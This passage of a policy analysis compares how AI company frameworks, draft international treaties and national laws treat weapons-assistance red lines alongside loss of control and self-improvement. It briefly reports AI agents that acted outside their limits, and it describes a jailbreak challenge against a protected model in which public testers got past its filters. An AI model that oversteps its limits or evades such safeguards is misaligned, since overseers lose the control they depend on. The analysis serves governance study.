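| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Adds safeguards and security, or holds the model back |

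OpenAI's Critical threshold is the closest of these to a red line, because it calls for a halt to development. But the same halt applies to Critical abilities in cybersecurity and self-improvement, so weapons have no special status. The halt also ends once OpenAI has worked out which safeguards would be enough and put them in place.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is unusually specific about who would benefit. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, which could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapons would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19's, or worse. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that this wording replaced a phrase about moderately resourced teams in May 2026, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. Nobody could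 responsibly test directly whether a model meets the new threshold, because a full experiment would involve designing a new weapon.

xAI's framework has the most exact number. Before release, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model refuses, however, and it does not show how much help someone would get after finding a way around the refusals.

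### Models that reached a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, although it had not established this. The protections included automated filters that block help with CBRN weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry and released it with additional safeguards. This was also a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

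Anthropic's later assessments were more definite. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's thresholds, Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, the known-weapons threshold, and could save even experts substantial time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold. Reaching CB-1 required the company to maintain its existing protections but did not require a pause.

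Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 5.5 were all released to the public. This followed the companies' rules, which allow release at the lower weapons thresholds once the required safeguards are in place. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached one of the company's Critical thresholds for the first time, in cybersecurity.

Treating a model as having reached a threshold also doesn't prove that it has the capability. OpenAI's governance framework confirms that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This is sensible, but it means that a company can treat a threshold as crossed because its tests were weak, not only because the model is strong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models from the same summer as ChatGPT agent and found no measurable gain on its main task.

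### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, ended that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

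In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic would then wait until its own protections were at least as good.

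"Highly capable" here means that a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but could not replace Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress, neither promise to delay would apply, even though weapons assistance comes first in Anthropic's table of thresholds. The company would have to extend its protections, but the policy would not require it to pause. It could still choose to do so, as it made explicit in April 2026. Once a model did reach the research threshold, the required safety argument would cover weapons too.

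### The European Union's four systemic risks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As METR's excerpts show, it specifies four systemic risks:

1. enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
2. loss of control;
3. cyber offence;
4. harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

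The weapons item covers models that significantly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This wording is very close to a phrase in President Biden's 2023 executive order, so the drafters probably started from an existing text.

The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The order in which the risks are listed has no legal effect, and a company could not satisfy the Code by writing detailed tiers for weapons and ignoring manipulation.

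Companies have found some risks easier to divide into tiers than others. OpenAI's governance framework has worked-out tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI calls most of the framework's loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It gives no separate tiers for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand.

### Scale of harm and the place of nuclear weapons

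Companies' definitions of severe harm vary widely. If companies ranked dangers by scale, these definitions should explain which dangers they list. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, figures that closely follow California's law. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk by examples such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", without giving a number.

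Chemical weapons fit poorly with the higher casualty thresholds. A nerve agent released in a railway station could easily kill more than 50 people, but killing thousands would be much harder. OpenAI still groups chemical weapons with biological ones, though it prioritizes biological tests because of their higher potential severity and uses the results as the indicator for both. The potential scale of harm thus seems to affect how much testing each danger gets within the category. Chemical weapons are probably included because of the older habit of treating the two together.

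A nuclear explosion in a city would meet any of these definitions. Yet the Preparedness Framework puts nuclear and radiological threats among its secondary "Research Categories", which have no thresholds, and Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for these threats either. OpenAI's governance framework explains that building a nuclear weapon takes a lot of expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It adds that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

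The physical obstacles support the narrower version of the scale explanation, which counts only the deaths that AI assistance would add. The need for secrecy is a separate reason, because it concerns whether a company can measure the danger and would apply even if AI assistance made a large difference.

Radiological weapons are harder to dismiss because they need no nuclear explosion. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and a consultancy, tested whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks in all four CBRN areas. Each scenario had to involve at least 100 casualties. Some participants used the model from the start, some used only public tools, and others planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Specialists who graded the plans without knowing which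 group had written them found expert-level instructions in several areas, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

This is one study, and written plans from a pre-release test cannot show that anyone could carry out an attack. But the study found its clearest effect for radiological weapons, where OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold. The companies' priorities evidently do not follow measured uplift very closely, though they could justify giving radiological devices less attention because one would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

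Loss of control is the hardest case for the scale explanation to cover, because its possible toll has no upper limit. Severity is only one of five criteria a danger must meet before OpenAI sets thresholds for it. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI leaves autonomous replication among its Research Categories because it considers its own account of how the harm would happen too immature.

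### Whether weapons assistance is easier to test

OpenAI includes "measurable" among its criteria, so testability affects its list. Biosecurity specialists have also asked for risks to be measurable. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop held in Paris in February 2025, where participants recommended moving from broad scenarios to specific indicators with if-then thresholds. The recommendation implies that existing indicators were not good enough, even in biology.

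Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used weapons assistance as his running example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and few of those want to. Karnofsky argued that a model that could act as such an expert would, in effect, give an adviser to any terrorist with access to it. He also thought people who disagree about whether or when models will gain this ability could still agree on what to do if they did.

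The example suits an if-then commitment because researchers can approximate its condition in an experiment with harmless tasks. Anthropic also used biological science capabilities as its example when it explained its if-then commitments in 2026. Karnofsky's link to Open Philanthropy is also consistent with the funding-network account, but the example would have been convenient for any author.

Red lines are harder to agree on when the danger is harder to define, as with AI self-improvement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided over whether a red line against it was a good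 idea.

Their main difficulty was that, as one forecasting researcher put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach the required score without being able to improve itself. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the concern, but researchers already use software to improve software, and nobody can say exactly where the forbidden kind starts. Participants also worried about verification, and about blocking useful work by setting a line too early. Several preferred compulsory reporting. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the reasons are more informative than the proportions.

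Anthropic had the same problem with its threshold for automated AI research. It revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

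Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic decided that it would not count as doubling if AI tools sped up research just as other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This holds even if progress would have collapsed without the tools, though another developer could reasonably decide otherwise.

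The thresholds for self-improvement have more numbers than the ones for weapons, which depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", but the numbers don't make them easy to test. One of OpenAI's Critical measures for self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration would already have happened by the time it was measured. A weapons test can give a warning before anyone misuses the model.

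If the testability explanation is right, the wording of weapons thresholds should also converge as tests improve. So far it has converged only partly. Many frameworks mention novices or non-experts, but the assumed level of training varies. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed biology degree from their biological tests, while Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

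The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. If a free model can already coach a novice to make such a weapon, a new model with the same ability gives substantial uplift on OpenAI's baseline but arguably none on Amazon's. Weapons assistance probably got onto the lists partly because it can be tested, but the companies still don't share a limit.

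### What the weapons item costs developers

Much of this record fits the argument that developers give up little by forbidding weapons help. Such help has almost no market, whereas hacking skill overlaps with the programming ability that companies sell, and developers want automated AI research for themselves. Consistent with this, weapons assistance has more thresholds than cyber operations or automated AI research, and Anthropic hesitated to set a cyber threshold partly because the same skills are useful.

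But filters that block help with mass-casualty weapons require extra computation and cause models to refuse some ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version of the company's filters added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run a model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Legitimate biologists are among the people most likely to be refused, so Anthropic offers exemptions to trusted users.

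Companies have also accepted extra computing and slower releases to guard against dangers other than mass-casualty weapons. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power, similar to that of Anthropic's early filters. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new safety requirements slow the release of models. The company introduced these measures after its agents had acted outside their limits, not after someone had misused a model to build a weapon.

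Limiting commercial losses may explain what companies promise to do when a model crosses a threshold better than it explains which dangers they chose. A company can keep selling a model that filters out help with weapons, but a pause gives competitors time to catch up. In 2026 Anthropic kept its filters and gave up its unconditional promise to pause, openly citing competition as the reason.

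## Draft treaties on frontier AI

The treaties that researchers and campaigners have drafted since 2023 would halt development by law, usually based on how much computation a developer uses in training. They mention weapons mainly as an example of what could go wrong. Nearly all company frameworks, by contrast, contain a threshold for weapons assistance, but they seldom require a halt when a model reaches it.

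### What would set off a halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the cap was 10²¹ arithmetic operations and that the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Any training run above the cap would violate such a rule, regardless of what the resulting model could do.

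Scholefield and colleagues proposed a more flexible agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It also sets a compute threshold, but crossing it triggers audits rather than a halt to development. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and evaluate each model above it at intervals during development. They "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they found such a risk, member states would have to make the developer pause.

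The paper lists CBRN weapons as an example of malicious use, after fake content and cyberattacks. A finding about pathogens could therefore trigger a pause, but so could any other risk the institutes consider "unacceptable", which the proposal does not define. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, describes the trigger in one sentence of its post *New AI safety treaty paper out* and gives loss of control as the only example.

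The clause also does not say whether doubt alone is enough for a pause, which the treaty would need to specify. Evaluators may be unable to tell whether a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4 and released the model with extra safeguards.

Weapons might matter more under this treaty than its wording suggests, because the institutes would decide which risks are unacceptable. The American institute already has instructions to focus on areas such as biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would probably find it easier to declare a weapons risk unacceptable than a risk of losing control. China had no official institute when the paper appeared, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. The two countries' evaluators could easily apply the same clause to different dangers.

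The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Article IV of their draft sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
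- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone training with more than 10²² operations must first show the code and data to the agreement's technical body, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Developers need no permission below 10²² operations. If a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, the other parties may assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, without having to prove what the model can do.

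Article IV also contains a capability trigger. The technical body can pause an approved training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Skill at designing pathogens would presumably qualify, although no operative article mentions biological or chemical weapons. This trigger is much weaker than the compute cap because the United States and China, the only initial members of the Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions. Either government could cancel a pause that affected one of its own companies, but neither could raise the cap if the other objected.

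*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such a halt should end. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a compute cap like MIRI's, but gives no figure for the cap. It recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the governments could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

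The conditions for ending the halt must address three dangers: rogue AI, catastrophic changes to society, and catastrophic misuse, for which Finke gives the example of engineered pandemics. Help with weapons could therefore prolong a halt, although it could not start one.

The paper's discussion of possible conditions shows how hard it might be to end a halt on these grounds. In one experiment, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

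| Draft | What halts development | Compute threshold | Who decides | Place of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above the cap | 10²¹ | Member states, which review the cap | Chemical Weapons Convention as a legal model |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding of unacceptable risk | No figure; leads to audits | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing | Example of misuse |
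| Scher and colleagues | Training above the cap, or "worrisome" capabilities | 10²⁴ for the ban, 10²² for monitoring | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Example of risk; conventions as models for procedure |
| Finke | Training above the cap | No figure | Member states, advised by a new organisation | Example of risk; misuse is a condition for raising the cap |

### Why the drafters count computation

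Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit the computation used in training. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while a developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance. They also want to act before a dangerous model exists, because after that governments have to control everyone who runs a copy as well as everyone who trains a new one.

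Computation is also easier to verify than ability. Advanced AI chips are expensive, come from very few manufacturers and draw a lot of power when thousands of them run together. The MIRI draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. Someone with the largest cluster that need not be declared could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold undetected, but would struggle to carry out a banned training run before anyone noticed.

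A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "meaningfully assist". Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so negotiators did not have to agree on which warheads were too dangerous.

Choosing a computing threshold for AI is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. The MIRI draft's ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The drafters set the limit low because they do not know how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

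Any fixed compute limit also becomes less strict over time. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. After slightly more than four years it would take 10²², which 16 chips can manage in a week. Their draft therefore bans research that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose AI. Governments would have to enforce this ban through interviews with researchers, embedded auditors and whistleblowers, which is much harder than counting chips. Finke accepts that a compute limit by itself would not stop AI from improving.

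### The case for capability triggers

A trigger based on capability does not stop harmless training, and it can catch a dangerous model that took little computation. For example, it would not stop a developer from training a hypothetical general assistant with 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the model turned out to be no help with weapons. It could still catch a hypothetical specialised biology model that was trained with only 5 × 10²¹ operations but can design a more transmissible virus.

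The MIRI draft bans the first model unless the technical body grants an exemption. It lets the second go ahead without oversight, because the model is below the monitoring threshold and the draft encourages research on particular applications such as drug discovery. A trigger for weapons assistance would do the opposite if the tests worked. The conditional treaty would require an audit of the first model and probably let training continue. It would not cover the second unless the safety institutes set a very low threshold or added another measure, which the proposal allows.

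This seriously weakens a compute cap as protection against biological weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order partly addressed the problem by setting a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Scher and colleagues could reply that their agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, and that governments can regulate biological tools separately.

Finke makes a related argument for capability limits. A compute cap is a proxy for danger, so governments need a separate rule for when to relax it, while a limit that described the danger accurately could stay in force indefinitely. The paper's examples are systems that can replicate themselves, do a large share of today's cognitive work or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level without human help. Weapons assistance is not among them. Finke also concedes that nobody has a definition of capability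 levels that would withstand deliberate evasion, and that governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

Testing is the main practical difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but that passing does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous. Righetti suggested designing tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers to intervene, for instance by pausing development, such as a hypothetical randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon.

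The trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this and found no gain on its main measure. If a treaty had required proof of uplift, the developers of the models it tested could have kept training. Supporters of capability triggers can say this would have been right because the models had not shown the feared ability. Critics can answer that the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit and finished too late to affect those models.

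A capability trigger can be stricter or looser than a compute cap, depending on how it treats uncertainty. Miotti and Wasil argued in another paper that developers should provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. An inconclusive trial would then justify a halt, whereas it would justify continuing if the burden were to prove danger.

The better trigger probably also depends on the danger. A capability trigger suits weapons assistance reasonably well because a model usually has to reach someone who wants a weapon before it can help make one. Evaluators therefore have some time after training to test it, and the developer can add filters or keep it private. Theft or open release could shorten that time, but there is still a stage at which a test could prevent the harm. A limit on training suits loss of control better. The MIRI drafters fear a system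 that could act against people by itself, and a test after training might come too late to prevent that.

This difference helps explain why weapons are marginal in these drafts. Scher and colleagues include new biological weapons among catastrophes that humanity "can probably survive", and consider AI that permanently takes power from people worse and harder to reverse. They rank dangers by scale more explicitly than most governments or companies do, and they do not put weapons first. The drafts are a small sample, though, and not independent of each other. MIRI and the Existential Risk Observatory both work mainly on threats to humanity's survival, so their drafts were likely to focus on loss of control.

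### The weapons conventions as models for institutions

A treaty on AI could use the biological and chemical weapons conventions in two ways. It could base its prohibitions on theirs, for instance by requiring states to stop developers from releasing models that help anyone make a chemical weapon. The Beijing scientists did something similar when they ruled out AI systems that help people violate either convention. Or it could copy the conventions' procedures for inspections, disputes and withdrawal, and apply them to something other than biological or chemical weapons.

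The MIRI draft uses weapons conventions only as a model for restricting AI itself, whereas the Beijing statement treated AI as something that might help a person get a weapon. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's basic prohibition follows Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. Under the draft, parties must not develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so, and must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited AI research.

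The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes much of its procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The CWC lets a party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects a violation. The draft adapts this to hidden chips and secret training runs, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. It also shortens the CWC's deadline for answering questions about compliance from ten days to five, because AI changes quickly. Its regular review conferences follow the model of the Biological Weapons Convention, but take place every three years instead of five.

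The MIRI draft is weaker than its model, the CWC, on challenge inspections. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, whereas the MIRI draft requires its Executive Council to agree unanimously. As long as that council consists of the United States and China, each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by placing monitors in declared data centres and protecting both countries' intelligence gathering. But challenge inspections are most useful for undeclared sites, which would have no monitors.

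The CWC's stronger rule has not been tested much either, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Scholefield and colleagues also compare these inspections with visits to AI developers and companies that rent out computing power. They suggest an international institution might arouse less suspicion than inspectors from rival states.

Modelling an AI treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) favours triggers based on compute. Chemical inspectors look for physical things such as factories and stocks of chemicals, and AI inspectors could likewise check chips' serial numbers and measure a data centre's electricity use. These checks would not show whether a model running there could explain how to culture a virus. To find that out, inspectors would have to test the model itself, which raises the problem of sharing sensitive material with rivals.

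Finke notes that no state has ever used the Biological Weapons Convention's withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members do not recognise it. For AI, the paper recommends four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and obliges the departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

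Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, and they list steps that countries could take immediately. These include hotlines, chip tracking, sharing the locations of large data centres, and US work with China on evaluation standards for CBRN risks, with biological weapons as the example. The work on standards modestly supports the legibility explanation, because the drafters left weapons out of their operative articles but included them among the subjects that the two governments could begin to discuss now. The drafters also describe a hypothetical plan for reaching the full agreement in stages. The two leaders' first joint declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but the plan does not mention a similar promise about pathogens.

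## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and existing national law

In September 2025, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Unlike the researchers who drafted treaties on frontier AI, they left governments to decide what should cause a halt, offering ten examples without endorsing any of them. Help with mass-casualty weapons is among the examples, and the organisers say it came up in every workshop they held afterwards. Yet the AI rules of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied hardly address it, although older laws against weapons work cover some of the same conduct.

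### The launch and the signatories

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch. They included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website later listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

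Several signatories knew the weapons problem well. Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and Jennifer Doudna helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Z.ai, the Beijing developer that accepted the Seoul Commitments under the name Zhipu, signed as a company, while OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. All four conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety also signed, so the call's Chinese support overlaps with the support that produced the Beijing statement.

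The call is only a few paragraphs long. Its list of escalating risks starts with engineered pandemics, followed by disinformation and the manipulation of people, including children. The call does not mention weapons or describe how AI would contribute to a pandemic. Listing pandemics first fits the ease-of-imagining explanation, since most readers in 2025 had lived through one, but the order of risks in one sentence is weak evidence.

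According to its website, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not focus on endorsing specific red lines, because scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. Leaving the red lines open probably helped attract signatories as varied as employees of AI companies and the protest group PauseAI. It also means that a signature is not evidence of support for any particular red line. Governments could meet the request with an agreement that covered only nuclear launch decisions and child sexual abuse material.

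### The ten examples

On the website, the six examples concerning uses are:

- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches;
- lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- AI systems that pass themselves off as human;
- child sexual abuse material and manipulative contact with children;
- persuasion beyond the level of human experts, aimed at large populations.

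The four examples concerning behaviours are:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
- the deployment of systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions;
- the development and deployment of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation;
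- the development of systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

The Global Call lists weapons assistance second among the behaviours and eighth overall. The item is also weaker than the two on loss of control, because it forbids only deployment, while they forbid developing certain systems. A developer that discovered during training that its model could design a pathogen could finish the training and keep the model in-house without crossing this line. The organisers offer these items only as examples and may not have chosen every verb carefully, but the difference fits the argument for limiting training mainly where a system could act by itself.

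The weapons item is also less detailed than the one on cyberattacks, which specifies three minimum cases, including fully autonomous attacks on well-protected infrastructure. The weapons item is one sentence long and, like the Beijing statement, relies on the two conventions without defining how much help counts. The campaign suggests that specialists in each field write their own, more detailed proposals. It points to the OPCW's March 2026 report, though the warning signs in that report describe users rather than models.

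The campaign uses weapons treaties mainly to show that agreement is possible. It notes that rival powers negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and that all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, have been destroyed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It makes the same argument with treaties on the ozone layer and the high seas. It also cites the 1997 landmine treaty as a precedent, but none of its ten examples of red lines would stop an AI system from helping someone make a landmine. A treaty against a weapon, even one the campaign cites, is therefore not enough to put that weapon on its list of red lines.

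### Six domains and seven

Between October 2025 and spring 2026, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. Participants included diplomats, AI company researchers and people from civil society. The organisers report that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with CBRN weapons, AI-driven hacking, loss of control, lethal autonomous weapons, large-scale manipulation, and harm to children.

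The best-documented workshop is a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, a conference that The Future Society held in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that 76 experts from 16 countries took part. They identified seven domains. Five cover the six above, with manipulation and children's safety combined, and the other two are AI systems in autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. CBRN threats are third in the document's opening list, fourth among its chapters and first in its annex, which is another reason not to infer much from position.

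The claim of independence is hard to accept. The Future Society co-organised the campaign, hosted the roundtable and wrote up the anonymised transcripts. It also wrote that insights from the campaign "directly informed" the session. Another workshop took place in Paris at the conference of IASEAI, a scholarly association whose interim director also runs the Berkeley centre behind the call. Many people invited to a workshop on AI red lines had presumably already read the campaign's examples.

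Six workshops with shared organisers are therefore much weaker evidence than six independently written lists. They are still some evidence, because officials and company researchers could have argued against including weapons assistance. The London participants also added two domains, so they were not simply approving a prepared list. But The Future Society cautions that the specific red lines do not represent full consensus. Keeping only the domains common to every workshop will also favour those that were already familiar.

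The London discussion of weapons focused mainly on the risk of AI giving biochemical expertise to malicious people, a narrower concern than the label CBRN suggests. Participants proposed a red line that would forbid AI systems from giving information that could help such people develop CBRN weapons, for instance by blocking formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone could use to make them. This is stricter than a capability threshold, because it doesn't compare the AI's help with what people could do without it. Read literally, it could stop a model from repeating a chemical structure printed in textbooks, or from helping a vaccine researcher with a viral protein. The group recommended controlled uplift studies for manipulation, but did not mention them in its recommendations on weapons.

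Existing law set weapons apart for these participants. The Future Society describes the domain as a "unique opportunity" for coordination because treaties already define what is forbidden. Several participants wanted to avoid negotiating a new and possibly weaker treaty, and proposed bringing court cases that would extend the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties to AI. This directly supports the treaty-precedent explanation, because the participants were explaining their own preferences.

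The plan looks difficult because neither the biological nor the chemical weapons convention lets one state take another to the International Court of Justice without the other's consent. A ruling would also bind governments, not the companies that release models.

The London participants broadly agreed that gradual alignment through existing coalitions and laws was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. The campaign had asked for an international agreement ten weeks earlier. Because the participants preferred to build on existing laws, what national laws already contain is important.

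### What 127 prohibitions cover

Schwab and colleagues collected the rules on general-purpose AI in force, adopted or proposed in their twenty jurisdictions by 30 July 2026. They found 127 prohibitions in statutes, official guidance, strategies and pending bills, and sorted them by whether each targets a capability, a use or an outcome. If a model could design nerve agents, a capability prohibition would bar the developer from releasing it, whoever its users were. A use prohibition would bar anyone from designing a nerve agent with it. An outcome prohibition would apply if the model contributed to a poisoning, whatever anyone had intended.

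Ninety of the prohibitions address a use of AI, 24 address a capability and 13 address an outcome. A regulator can enforce a capability prohibition by testing the model before release, but has to wait for misconduct or harm before enforcing the others. About half of the use prohibitions are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions.

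| Danger | Among the campaign's ten examples | Among the six recurring domains | Among the seven Athens domains | Prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Loss of control | Yes, twice | Yes | Yes | Several, mostly Emirati |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outside the study |
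| Manipulation, children's safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Among the most numerous |
| Surveillance, AI in courts | Surveillance only | No | Yes | 15 |
| AI control of infrastructure | No | No | Yes | 0 |

Every list in the table includes CBRN weapons, but only one prohibition concerns them. Conversely, the European Union's bans on practices such as scraping facial images and inferring political opinions from biometric data fit none of the six recurring domains, though they belong to the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study. The six domains cover 43 percent of the prohibitions, and the seven Athens domains cover 54 percent.

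Existing national instruments prohibit loss of control more often than weapons assistance, which fits poorly with both the treaty-precedent and the legibility explanations. However, nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from Emirati instruments, such as ethics principles stating that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. A government gives up little by adopting a general principle of this kind. Other jurisdictions address the same danger with emergency shutdown switches or human approval of critical actions, and no two of these approaches use the same threshold.

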